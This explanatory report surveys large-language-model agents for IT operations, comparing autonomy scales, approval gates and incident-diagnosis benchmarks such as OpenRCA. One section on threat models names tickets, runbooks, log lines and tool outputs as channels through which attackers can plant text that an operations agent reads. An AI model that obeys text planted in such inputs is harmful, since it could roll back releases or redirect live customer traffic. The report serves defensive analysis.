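# Missing Common Terms, Benchmark Tasks and Threat Models for AI Agents in IT Operations

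## Operations agents and the three things said to be missing

IT operations is the work of keeping computer networks and software services running. Operators watch for problems, find their causes, fix them, and release changes without breaking the system. An operations agent is a system built on a large language model that does part of this work, choosing its own queries or actions over several steps. Some agents only investigate, but others can undo a release or redirect traffic, so their mistakes can directly affect customers.

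Large operators already build operations agents. Google's paper *AI in SRE* describes autonomous agents that mitigate incidents (AI Operator) and a separate set of guardrails on what agents may execute (Actus). The paper's reason for using agents is that coding assistants let developers ship changes faster than people can review them or deal with the failures. A Google Cloud blog post, also titled *AI in SRE*, describes AI handlers that take alerts before engineers see them and stresses controls against unwanted changes to production, the live system that customers use.

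Research on such agents comes from networking, systems, software engineering and security, and each community has its own habits. In the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) argue that the field lacks shared terms for autonomy, a stable set of evaluation tasks, and a threat model that fits the tools these agents use. The survey was first posted in May 2026 and later published in *Computer Science Review*. How serious those gaps are depends on what operators do and what their tools can access or change.

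### What operators work with

A modern online service rarely runs as one program. A shop's website may consist of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that call one another over a network. One shows the catalogue, another holds the basket, and another takes the payment. Teams release new versions of each separately, and putting a new version onto the running system is called a deployment. If the payment program slows down, every program that waits for it slows down too, and some will resend their requests, which adds load. As a result, the program with the worst symptoms is often not the one that caused the problem.

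Operators cannot see inside such a system, so they rely on telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common conventions for this data, names three kinds in its *Observability primer*. Metrics are numbers recorded at intervals, such as memory use or response time. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they work. Traces follow a single request through every service it touches. Bilal and colleagues point out a weakness in each that matters to a human or AI investigator. Very different failures can leave the same pattern in the metrics, logs vary in form between components, and systems usually keep only a sample of their traces. An alert is an automatic warning that a signal has crossed a limit.

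IT operations also involve a good deal of written material besides telemetry. A ticket records a problem and who is dealing with it. A runbook gives instructions for handling a known kind of problem. Change records show who released what and who approved it. These texts contain knowledge that metrics don't, but they go out of date, and a runbook may well name a command that a recent release removed. Bilal and colleagues sort such material by trust, treating policies written as code as authoritative, runbooks and tickets as advisory, and chat logs or log lines that outsiders can influence as untrusted. A language model receives all of it as text, so something other than the text has to indicate how far each source can be trusted.

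### The stages of an incident

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as an interval in which a service violates, or credibly threatens to violate, an operational objective. The objective is usually a service-level objective (SLO), a numerical target such as "99 of every 100 checkouts finish within two seconds".

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose new release keeps objects in memory without limit. Memory fills up, the program pauses repeatedly to clear it, payment calls slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the extra traffic pushes response times past the objective. The alert reports a symptom, and the orders that customers abandon are the impact. The root cause is the release, because they define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator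 could have acted. Restarting the program would bring response times down for a while but would not fix the fault. An incident can also have several root causes that only do harm together.

They divide the handling of an incident into six stages.

| Stage | What it produces | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A judgement that behaviour is abnormal, with the interval affected and the severity | False-alert rate, delay before detection |
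| Triage | Related alerts grouped into one incident, with a known failure class and an owner | Routing accuracy, time to assign |
| Localisation | A ranked list of the services, changes or pieces of code most likely to contain the cause | Whether the true cause is among the top few |
| Diagnosis | An explanation of the mechanism, with evidence and stated uncertainty | Accuracy of the cause, quality of the evidence |
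| Mitigation | A plan, action or escalation that restores the objective | Recovery time, side effects, success of any reversal |
| Learning | A new runbook, test, monitor or written review | Whether the same incident recurs |

People handling a real incident do not work through the table in order; they return to diagnosis when a mitigation fails. Success at one stage also does not guarantee success at the next. A system that ranks the payment service first has localised the fault but not explained it. Even a correct explanation of the memory problem does not establish that going back to the old version is safe, because if the release also changed the structure of a database, the old version may be unable to read the new data.

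### SRE, AIOps, NetOps and AgentOps

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice of running large services using engineering methods and explicit targets. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, lists SRE's main tools. These include the error budget, which is the amount of failure a target allows. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time, for example, may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The list also includes the blameless postmortem, a written review that looks for causes without assigning blame, and chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately inject faults to test the safeguards.

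AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) is older than language models. It uses statistics and machine learning to detect anomalies, sort alerts and rank suspected causes. Most AIOps methods follow the same steps for every incident. They take in data and produce a score or a label, and a person decides what to do with it.

NetOps is the operation of communication networks, including configuring devices, steering traffic and rolling out changes safely. It has a stronger tradition of checking than most software work. Tools such as Batfish analyse a proposed configuration before anyone installs it and test, for example, whether one machine could still reach another. Bilal and colleagues caution that devices do not all update at the same instant, so a network can pass through an unsafe arrangement on its way to a correct one.

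An operations agent differs from the fixed AIOps pipeline because its intermediate findings decide what it does next. Bilal and colleagues write the situation as a control loop:

xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ), oₜ ~ O(oₜ | xₜ)

Here xₜ is the true state of the service at time t, which the agent never sees, and oₜ is what its tools return. The agent's action, aₜ, helps to determine the next state. The agent therefore always has partial evidence, and its actions change that evidence. For example, a restart that clears a program's memory also removes the evidence that memory was the problem.

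The surveys define agents differently. Bilal and colleagues call a system agentic if it maintains state across steps, selects tools or actions, and executes multi-step plans. Zhao and colleagues require any two of four properties: an explicit operational goal, a persistent set of hypotheses, repeated selection of observations or tools, and a decision to stop, escalate or act on new evidence. A program that has a goal and a running list of hypotheses but doesn't choose tools or actions would meet Zhao and colleagues' definition but not Bilal and colleagues'. The surveys also classify copilots differently, which retrieve material or give advice while a person carries out the work. Zhao and colleagues distinguish them from operational agents, while Bilal and colleagues count a read-only copilot as the least autonomous kind of agent.

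The term "AgentOps" is easily confused with the subject of this report. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses "AgenticOps" for agents that maintain traditional systems and "AgentOps" for the maintenance of agent systems themselves. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, claimed to be the first to set out AgentOps systematically. An agent that investigates a slow website is doing AgenticOps, while an engineer who discovers that the agent gave up too early is doing AgentOps. The engineer's job can be awkward because such a run may show no error. Anyone who deploys an operations agent takes on both kinds of work, but this report covers only AgenticOps.

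### A slow checkout

Suppose a shop deploys a new version of its checkout service. Twenty minutes later, response times exceed the objective, an alert fires, and a ticket opens. (The example is based on one in Bilal and colleagues, where a service slows after a routine deployment.) An operations agent with five tools picks up the ticket.

| Tool | What it returns or changes | Class |
|---|---|---|
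| Query metrics | Response times, error rates, memory use | Read |
| Search logs | Lines written by programs, some containing text that customers typed | Read |
| Read tickets and runbooks | Reports from staff and customers; written procedures | Read |
| Roll back a release | Puts the previous version back in place | Propose or execute |
| Shift traffic | Sends some requests to another copy of the service | Propose or execute |

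The classes come from Bilal and colleagues, who split an agent's tools into those that retrieve evidence, those that produce a report, plan or draft change, and those that apply a change to an operating system or service. The first three tools are easy to place, but the last two depend on how the organization has set them up. A "roll back" tool proposes a change if calling it files a request that an engineer must then apply, but executes the change if the call itself replaces the running version. An executing tool may also have a gate, a check outside the model that must pass before the change goes through, such as an engineer's approval.

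The difference between proposing and executing matters even in this small case. The metrics show that the slowdown began minutes after the deployment, and the logs show calls to the payment service timing out. The runbook's fix, written last year, is to shift traffic to a second site. If that site already runs the new release, shifting traffic will only move the problem there. An agent that follows the runbook with a proposing tool makes a bad suggestion, which an engineer can catch. With an ungated executing tool, the same agent redirects live customers. The agent has the same capability in both cases, meaning what it is able to work out and do, but different authority, meaning what it may do without a new human decision.

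### The three-part claim and how to test it

Bilal and colleagues make their claim in a single sentence of the introduction and don't say when a gap would count as closed. They also propose remedies, including a ladder of autonomy and what they call an assurance contract. Their claim is therefore best read as being about what the field shares, since publishing a proposal doesn't mean the field has adopted it. The three tests that follow come from this report, not the survey.

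Terms for autonomy are shared if two assessors with the same facts about an agent assign it the same level. Say the checkout agent may roll back a release by itself at night but needs approval during the day. One assessor grades the most it can ever do alone, and another grades how it works most of the time. Both are careful, but they disagree because the scale does not specify which to grade. Researchers can measure agreement by having people code the same systems separately and calculating how far they agree beyond chance. Bilal and colleagues did not do this for their own ladder, and instead settled borderline cases by discussion within the team. Discussion can make labels consistent, but it does not show whether an outsider would assign the same ones.

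*Stable tasks.* Evaluation tasks are stable if the same agent scores the same, within stated error, in another laboratory or another month. Suppose two laboratories each draw 100 new incidents from the same source and run an agent whose true success rate is 40%. In 19 cases out of 20, chance alone will produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between their results. A ten-point difference could therefore be due to chance alone, but readers can't tell this if a benchmark reports only a percentage without a margin of error. Scores can also change because the company behind the model updates it, or because a live test system behaves differently from one run to the next.

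The survey's phrase "stable set" of tasks can also be read more broadly, to mean that researchers agree on which tasks to use. Bilal and colleagues complain that three recent benchmarks, with different task units and interfaces, "do not support a single leaderboard". Repeatability doesn't require such agreement, since ten benchmarks that measure ten different things can each be repeatable. Repeatability seems the better place to start, because agreeing on a task is of little use if the task gives a different answer each time.

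A threat model describes what needs protection, who might attack it, what abilities they have, and which inputs they could use. An agent's tool surface is the set of tools it can call, along with each tool's permissions and the data each returns to the agent. A threat model matches the tool surface if it covers every tool the agent can call and every input it reads.

The checkout agent's list of inputs is longer than its list of tools. A customer can file a ticket, and may also be able to write into the logs unintentionally if the program records the delivery address from each failed order. Any staff member with access can edit a runbook, and the rollback tool returns a status message that the agent will read before its next step. Bilal and colleagues name tickets, documents and telemetry strings among the surfaces an attacker can reach. A threat model that covers only chat messages to the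 agent would miss all of these inputs.

Coverage is a weak standard, since a complete list of entry points does not show that any defence works. An operator can also lose coverage by changing the agent. If the shop gives it a sixth tool, such as one that reads customer emails, the old threat model no longer lists every entry point.

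## How autonomy is defined for operations agents

An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how much an agent does without people. Operators can use these levels to decide how closely to supervise an agent, and researchers can use them to compare agents they didn't build. Both uses depend on readers understanding a label the same way, but a label's meaning currently varies between scales. For example, an agent at "Level 3" acts without approval on Google's scale but needs approval on the scale that Zhao and colleagues use.

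The checkout agent makes a convenient test case. Suppose the shop can install it in any of four forms:

- The *summariser* condenses logs and metrics that an engineer has already collected.
- The *investigator* chooses its own queries, but can only read.
- The *supervised agent* investigates and can also roll back a release, once an engineer approves that particular rollback.
- The *automatic agent* rolls back releases unasked, within limits that the shop approved in advance.

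One language model could power all four. They differ in the tools they can call and in when a person has to agree.

### Where the numbered levels come from

Numbered levels of automation are much older than language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-step scale for how a person and a computer might share decisions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used a version of it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At step 1 the computer gives no help. At step 4 it suggests one course of action, at step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At step 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at step 10 it acts and ignores the person.

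The 2000 paper's larger contribution was to divide work into four functions that can each be automated to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues listed these as gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The investigator gathers and analyses almost everything but changes nothing, so a single number for its autonomy would combine high automation of the first two functions with none of the last. Zhao and colleagues link their own scale to human-factors research of this kind, and Google's scale, which assigns separate functions to people or software, has a similar structure.

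Most people know autonomy levels from cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes J3016, which defines six levels of driving automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises them. At Level 2, the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3, the car handles all of the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no driver under specific conditions, and at Level 5 it never needs one.

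The driving levels don't fit operations work very well. They are defined by who watches the road and who takes over when something goes wrong, not by whether a person approves each manoeuvre, which is often the most important distinction for an operations agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels to AI agents in general, as A.0 to A.5, but change the meaning of level 3. They assign the duty to be ready to take control to A.2. An A.3 agent does most of the work alone and relies on its principal, the person or system that directs it, for "critical determinations".

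Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, set the driving levels beside four other scales, and the entries at Level 3 have little in common:

- a car that drives itself with a human as fallback;
- a medical robot that carries out a plan a person selected;
- an AI system whose actions go ahead unless a person vetoes them;
- a program in which a model picks a single next action from a list that people wrote;
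- a model that can finish tasks lasting from under an hour to a few hours.

The first three describe how a person and a machine divide the work. The program is a type of software design, and the last entry is a measure of ability.

### Current scales for agents

Google defines five levels of autonomy by assigning each of five functions to people or software. At L1, software monitors and investigates, while people decide on a fix and carry it out. At L2, software can also carry out the fix, but a person must approve the plan first. At L3, software also approves the fix in specific, well-defined scenarios, and people often just receive a notice. An L4 system would manage a whole incident, trying a series of fixes, watching their effects and adjusting its approach when one failed, even in incidents that no simple playbook covers. Google treats the move from L2 to L3 as the critical step because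 it ends real-time human approval.

Google's table of levels calls the third function "Mitigate", but its explanatory text calls it "Approval". The difference matters at L2, where the table assigns "Mitigate" to a human and "Actuate" to automation. Read literally, this means a person mitigates the incident while software makes the change that mitigates it. The row makes sense if the column is read as "Approval". A smaller mismatch occurs at L0, where the table assigns monitoring to automation but the text describes every activity as human-driven. Google also lists under L1 a command-line assistant that engineers can use to start a traffic shift, so it is debatable whether the engineer or the assistant "actuates" the change. A careful reader can work out what Google means, but two assessors using only the table might well disagree.

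Zhao and colleagues also number their levels from L0 to L4, but they rank authority.

| Level | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank data that someone supplies |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend |
| L2, read-only investigator | Run its own series of queries |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare or execute a bounded action that a person has explicitly approved |
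| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and execute reversible actions approved in advance |

They define a level by the strongest behaviour a system performs "without a new human decision". L3, the supervised agent, fits that definition awkwardly, because an agent that needs an engineer to approve each rollback does not roll back without a new human decision. On a strict reading it would sit at L2, as an investigator that can also draft changes. The table makes the intention clear enough, but an assessor working from the definition alone could rate the agent one level lower.

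Bilal and colleagues use names instead of numbers. Their ladder has four rungs: read-only copilot, analyst, write-limited planner–executor, and closed-loop controller. They describe each rung *k* by its tools and gates:

Aₖ = (Tₖʳᵉᵃᵈ, Tₖʷʳⁱᵗᵉ, Gₖ)

The first set contains the read-only tools, the second contains the tools that propose or execute changes, and Gₖ contains the gates that no action may bypass.

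Because the rungs are based on tools, an assessor can check much of a rating against a list of permissions. The boundaries between rungs are still imprecise, though. The planner–executor rung covers both agents that only propose changes for an engineer to apply and agents that also apply changes themselves. The analyst rung is labelled "read-mostly", and its gates rule out "unsupervised write execution", so it is unclear whether an analyst could make a supervised change.

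*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the work and can take over at any point. A *consultant* gives feedback and direction, but may have no way to take direct control. An *approver* hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

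To show that these roles don't depend on ability, they describe one agent with the same model, tools and research task at all five levels. Only the user's part in the work changes. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

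### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework written at ExxonMobil that puts capability and permission on separate scales. Capability runs from C1, which covers things like pattern-recognition models, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. Permission starts at A1, where a person triggers each small task. An A2 agent may advise, an A3 agent may act under supervision, an A4 agent may pursue a goal without step-by-step oversight, and an A5 agent holds delegated authority.

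Reviewers first rate capability, which determines the highest permission level allowed. They then lower the permission level if the risk is unacceptable. A project that is still too risky at A1 goes back for redesign.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems already in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its component agents each rate C3, but together they can chain detection, diagnosis and repair, so the whole system rates C4. The company allows it only A3, because an unsupervised job to refill missing data could corrupt other systems downstream. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but may only advise (A2), because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. These cases show that a company can use the distinction in practice, but not whether it set the levels well.

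The ceiling, which means a C1 tool can never go past A1, is harder to defend. Zhao and colleagues point out that a controller with no general diagnostic ability can still execute one pre-approved recovery action. A fixed rule that restarts a crashed program is one example, and an operator may trust it more than a cleverer agent because it does only one thing. Zheng and colleagues accept in their text that a less capable system might get more freedom within a tight scope, but their table of ceilings does not allow this.

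Google also separates capability from autonomy, though less formally. Its investigation dashboards have their own scale of four analytical capabilities, and the paper explains that Capability 4, identifying the root cause, is different from autonomy level L4.

### The checkout agent on each scale

None of these sources rates the checkout agent, so the placements below are inferred from their definitions. Where a definition supports two placements, both are listed. J3016 covers only vehicles, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's adaptation of it is used instead.

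| Scale | Summariser | Investigator | Supervised agent | Automatic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step scale (2000 version) | 1 | 4, if it recommends a fix | 5 | 7, if it reports afterwards |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.1 | A.2 or A.3 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Google | L1 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
| Bilal and colleagues | Copilot | Analyst | Planner–executor | Planner–executor or closed-loop controller |
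| Feng and colleagues | Operator (L1) | Consultant, approver or observer (L3–L5) | Approver (L4) | Approver (L4) or observer (L5) |
| Zheng and colleagues (permission) | A1 or A2 | A2 | A3 | A3, if the rollback is reversible |

The two scales that look most alike, Google's and the one by Zhao and colleagues, assign the same level only to the summariser. Google's L3 is the automatic agent, which rolls back without approval, whereas L3 on the Zhao scale is the supervised agent, which needs approval to do so. A manager who knew only the Zhao scale and heard that an agent ran at Google's L3 would wrongly assume that an engineer approved every rollback.

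Zhao and colleagues split read-only work into two levels and Google doesn't, which offsets the scales by one. Subtracting one from the higher number doesn't reconcile them, because at the top they measure different things. Zhao and colleagues limit L4 to reversible actions that someone approved beforehand. Google's L4 requires a system to handle unfamiliar incidents and revise its own plan, so it depends on ability as much as permission. Zhao and colleagues have no level for such a system.

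The user-role scale gives the strangest result, because it can rate the investigator above the supervised agent. If the investigator works from start to finish without consulting anyone, the engineer is only an observer, so the investigator rates L5 although it can't change anything. The supervised agent, which can alter the live service, rates L4. Feng and colleagues are consistent here, since they treat the power to change things as agency rather than autonomy, but an operator who read the level as a measure of danger would be badly misled. They also define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which is awkward for operations. If an automatic alert starts the investigation, the engineer who later approves the rollback is arguably not the user.

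Zheng and colleagues put the supervised agent and the automatic agent at the same level, A3, which covers actions that a person approves and unapproved actions that someone can reverse. Whether an unapproved rollback fits A3 could therefore depend on the release, because rolling back a release that has changed the database may do damage that nobody can simply undo.

### What a level is attached to

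The scales also differ in whether the level applies to a whole agent, a tested behaviour or a single action. The two assessors described earlier disagreed about a checkout agent that needs approval only by day. Zhao and colleagues would give it the higher level because they rate a system by its strongest behaviour.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the tools or the environment, so an agent given an extra tool could not keep its old rating.

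Google can assign an autonomy level to a unit as small as a single request. Its mitigation agent works at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents, and a safety check can lower a request from L3 to L2. Under this approach, the night-and-day agent needs no overall level because each rollback has its own. That settles the dispute between the two assessors, but it leaves no single level to enter on a procurement form.

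Another choice is whether to rate what an agent could do or what someone has tested. Zhao and colleagues rate only the behaviour that a study evaluated. This makes sense for researchers, who shouldn't credit a system with untested authority. It is less helpful to security staff, because an agent whose study covered only diagnosis would rate L2 even if the installed version had a working rollback tool.

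These choices affect how many published agents a survey reports as able to change a system. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and found that two (9%) exercised write authority. Bilal and colleagues placed five of their 13 operational systems (38%) on the planner–executor rung and found none with broad, independently assured closed-loop control. The surveys chose different systems, so their scales can't explain the whole gap. But one of the five systems on the planner–executor rung did not execute anything, and Zhao and colleagues might well not have counted it.

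### Whether assessors agree

Having several scales would matter less if assessors using any one of them reached the same answer. Cihon and colleagues tested this on ten applications connected with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models. Three researchers scored each application by reading its code, without running it. Five of the applications were the most popular projects that depended on AutoGen, and the team picked the other five for their significance.

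The raters gave each application a lower, middle or higher autonomy score on five attributes. Two concern impact (the actions an application can take and the environment it runs in), and three concern oversight (how freely its component agents interact, how often a person has to give input, and how well people can observe what it does). Many scores follow from a setting in the code. For example, the setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy score for human input.

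To measure agreement they used Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement between raters, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial, but it varied considerably by attribute.

| Attribute | Fleiss' kappa |
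|---|---|
| Interaction among component agents | 0.67 |
| Human input | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

The raters agreed least about what an application can do, which is probably the attribute an operator would care about most. Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, which makes it hard to determine the possible actions from the code. However, the low kappa of 0.30 may exaggerate the problem. Eight of the ten applications received the highest score for actions, and two received the middle one. If the individual ratings fell in the same proportions, raters would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed about 78% of the time. With only ten applications, both the kappa and the agreement rate are rough.

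The applications were mostly general platforms and tools for work such as research and coding, so the result may not carry over to operations. An operations agent could well be harder to rate this way. For example, the deployment system's settings can determine whether the checkout agent's rollback tool proposes or executes a change, and a person reading the agent's code never sees those settings. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools has more autonomy than one that needs approval after every mouse click. Their categories can't settle this, and they suggest the answer may depend on what kind of action the approval covers.

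Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation" in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level.

They offer this method as a sketch, and it has a serious flaw for operations. It measures how much help an agent needs, but an operator wants to know how much supervision the agent gets. Suppose the automatic agent often picks the wrong release to roll back. It would fail when working alone and receive a low autonomy level, even though it rolls back live releases without anyone's approval. The method makes the autonomy level depend on capability, which Feng and colleagues designed the scale to exclude.

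The operations scales have less supporting evidence than this small study provides. One of Zheng and colleagues' design principles is that different reviewers should reach consistent conclusions, but they leave the study of how ratings vary to future work.

### Telecoms and its shared scale

Telecoms operators already have a common scale. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, defines six levels of autonomous network: manual operation (L0), assisted (L1), partial (L2), conditional (L3), high (L4) and full autonomy (L5). The names of the middle levels resemble those used for cars. As in Google's method, each level assigns kinds of work to people, systems or both. This work includes carrying out changes, monitoring and analysing the state of the network, and making decisions.

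A TM Forum level describes how an operator carries out some part of its network operations, such as fault handling. Assessors break that work into tasks, score the tasks and combine the scores, so a result can fall between two whole levels. Operators often assess themselves, sometimes with outside review. The checkout agent would have no level of its own under this method, though it could raise the score of the fault-handling work it took part in.

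The shared scale gives operators a common vocabulary and a way to track progress, but it doesn't establish that assessors apply it the same way. An operator that has publicly promised to reach Level 4 has a reason to score itself generously, and self-assessment alone provides no check on that.

Combining scores can also hide differences between networks. Suppose one network scores 4 on three of four equally weighted tasks and 0 on the fourth, because a person still makes every decision in that task. Another scores 3 on all four. Both average 3, so the average alone doesn't show which network still has a person making every decision in one task.

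Two teams could fairly easily test how consistent TM Forum's method is by scoring the same network separately and publishing how often their task scores matched. It is unclear how well the method would do.

### One number or a profile

The averaging problem is part of a wider objection that any single level hides too much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose describing an agent by a profile of its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment. They grade it by how much the agent can change and how consequential its environment is, from E.0 for any system that only observes to E.5 for comprehensive control of a physical environment. The investigator could then score high on autonomy but E.0 on efficacy, so it would not appear more dangerous than an agent that can roll back a release.

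Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's categories of environment need some work before an operator could use them. The categories are simulated environments, environments that an agent affects only through people, and physical environments. A live checkout service fits none of these, because it is software that real customers depend on and that the agent changes directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the efficacy grades initial guidance and say that practitioners should help refine them.

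There is also no settled list of dimensions. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find that "agent" still lacks a standard definition, and they group ways of evaluating agents under five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency of memory, context and intent over time). Only autonomy appears by name in both this list and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, although two other dimensions overlap. Cihon and colleagues scored a different set of five attributes. People who disagree about an agent's level may therefore be disagreeing about which dimensions to use.

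A single level has practical advantages too. Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers, lawyers and risk staff all have to assess agents, and that people may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. A single level also lets a company write a short rule, such as requiring a senior manager's consent for anything above A3.

Assessors can resolve most of their disagreements about the checkout agent once they know which of its tools can change the live service, whether a person must approve each change, and when that requirement lapses. A profile can state all this in one line, such as "Can roll back releases; needs approval by day; acts alone at night." The shop's staff can check that line against the agent's actual permissions, and anyone who needs a number for a report can derive one from it on the report's scale.

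Separate scores also show where assessors disagree, as the breakdown by attribute did for Cihon and colleagues.

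## Tests on recorded incidents

Researchers can test an operations agent on the records of an old incident without touching a running system. These tests are easy to repeat and can't harm customers, but they support only some claims about what an agent can do. Bilal and colleagues arrange evaluation methods in five steps, from least to most realistic.

| Step | What the agent faces | What a good result supports |
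|---|---|---|
| Static questions | Fixed questions about logs, tickets or procedures | The model can write plausible operational text |
| Replay of tool use | Its own choice of queries, with answers from stored data | The agent gathers useful evidence and knows when to stop |
| Sandbox | A simulator or copy of the system where it can try changes | Its plans hold up against policies and dependencies |
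| Live testbed | A running system in which researchers cause faults | It copes with evidence that is incomplete and keeps changing |
| Canary with rollback | A change to a small part of a system first, with a rule for undoing it | It can make limited changes and recover from bad ones |

Benchmarks made from recorded incidents belong to the first two steps, though several fall between them. In those, the agent chooses its own queries, as in a replay, but is scored only on its final answer, as in a quiz.

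### OpenRCA

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *OpenRCA* from 335 recorded failures in a telecoms database, a bank and an online market, which they describe as enterprise systems. The records contain over 68 GB of telemetry, or about 523 million lines.

For each failure, the agent receives the telemetry, a question in ordinary English, and lists of all the possible components and reasons. The question specifies the system, a 30-minute window and the number of failures in that window. In one example, a failure occurred in the market system between 9:00 and 9:30 on 20 March 2022. The correct component is "shippingservice-1", and the correct reason is "container read I/O load", which means the program was reading too much from disk.

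A complete answer gives the component, the reason and the start time. Each question requires one, two or all three of these elements, which Xu and colleagues picked at random. The agent gets one point if every requested element is right and zero otherwise. A start time counts as right if it is within a minute of the actual time.

The questions therefore vary a lot in difficulty. The telecoms failures have only five possible reasons, so a random guess at the reason for a single failure would be right about one time in five. A guess is very unlikely to be right when a question requires all three elements.

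The telemetry was far too large for a model to read, so Xu and colleagues first gave models samples of it. Claude 3.5 solved 3.88% of the cases from an even sample of the metrics, and 5.37% when engineers chose the most helpful metrics. The researchers then built an agent in which one component directs the investigation and another writes and runs Python code over the full telemetry. With this agent, Claude 3.5 solved 38 cases, or 11.34%.

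Scores have since risen to between 35% and 40%. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) identifies RCAFlow, which turns troubleshooting documents into workflows, as the strongest previously published system. RCAFlow solved 40.44% of the bank cases, 34.46% of the market cases and 47.06% of the telecoms cases, or 130 of all 335 cases (39%). A third-party tracker, LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, lists only Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%. With 335 cases, chance alone gives each of these totals a margin of about five points, so the gap between them is not good evidence that RCAFlow is better.

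Much of RCAFlow's score depends on the knowledge base its developers gave it about the three systems. Without it, RCAFlow solved only 40 cases, two more than the 2025 agent.

Gopal and Krishnan tested the value of such knowledge directly. They extracted the unusual measurements from each incident once and gave every version of their agent the same evidence. The market data come from two deployments with the same layout and kinds of fault. They had a model use failures from one deployment to write rules about which measurements point to which fault, then tested the rules on 78 cases from the other. The agent solved 11 cases without rules, 28 with these rules, and 15 with rules that a model wrote from only the fault labels and metric names.

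They also removed a five-step investigation procedure from the agent's instructions. With neither the procedure nor the rules, the agent solved 22 cases instead of 11, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Local knowledge seems to matter more here than a disciplined method, as it may for human engineers. The shop therefore can't use an OpenRCA score to predict how an agent would handle the checkout service, because nobody has written the rules for it yet.

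The successor, OpenRCA 2.0, has 500 cases. Fang, Yang and colleagues built it because existing datasets label the root cause but not the path from the cause to the symptom. To label that path, they use deliberately injected faults instead of natural incidents. They know where each incident started, so they can work forwards from the fault to its effects. *DataTrace* (2026), a related benchmark for faults in data systems, reports that *OpenRCA 2.0* found many correct identifications to be ungrounded.

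### Cloud-OpsBench, RCAEval and TeleEval-OS

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is meant to be a reproducible test of agents that investigate cloud systems. It replays saved states of systems that run on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares this benchmark with others and cites its root-cause accuracy of 76% but "evidence-closure rate" of only 38% as a sign that diagnoses often lack grounding. If both rates cover the same cases, at least half of the correct answers failed the evidence test.

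RCAEval is older in style and was not originally designed to test language-model agents. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), a thesis by one of its developers, describes 735 failures of 11 types, collected from three microservice applications. The researchers injected the faults, so there is rarely doubt about which service is faulty. However, the name "RCAEval" can refer to different sets of cases. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026), which tests language-model agents on RCAEval, uses 270 cases and describes those as the benchmark.

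TeleEval-OS covers a different kind of work, which Bilal and colleagues describe as 13 subtasks in scheduling telecoms operations, from creating a ticket to resolving it, closing it and assessing the work. An agent could do well on many of these subtasks without being able to find the cause of a failure, so its score would be a poor predictor of its performance on OpenRCA.

The diagnosis benchmarks also differ in their oracle, the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct.

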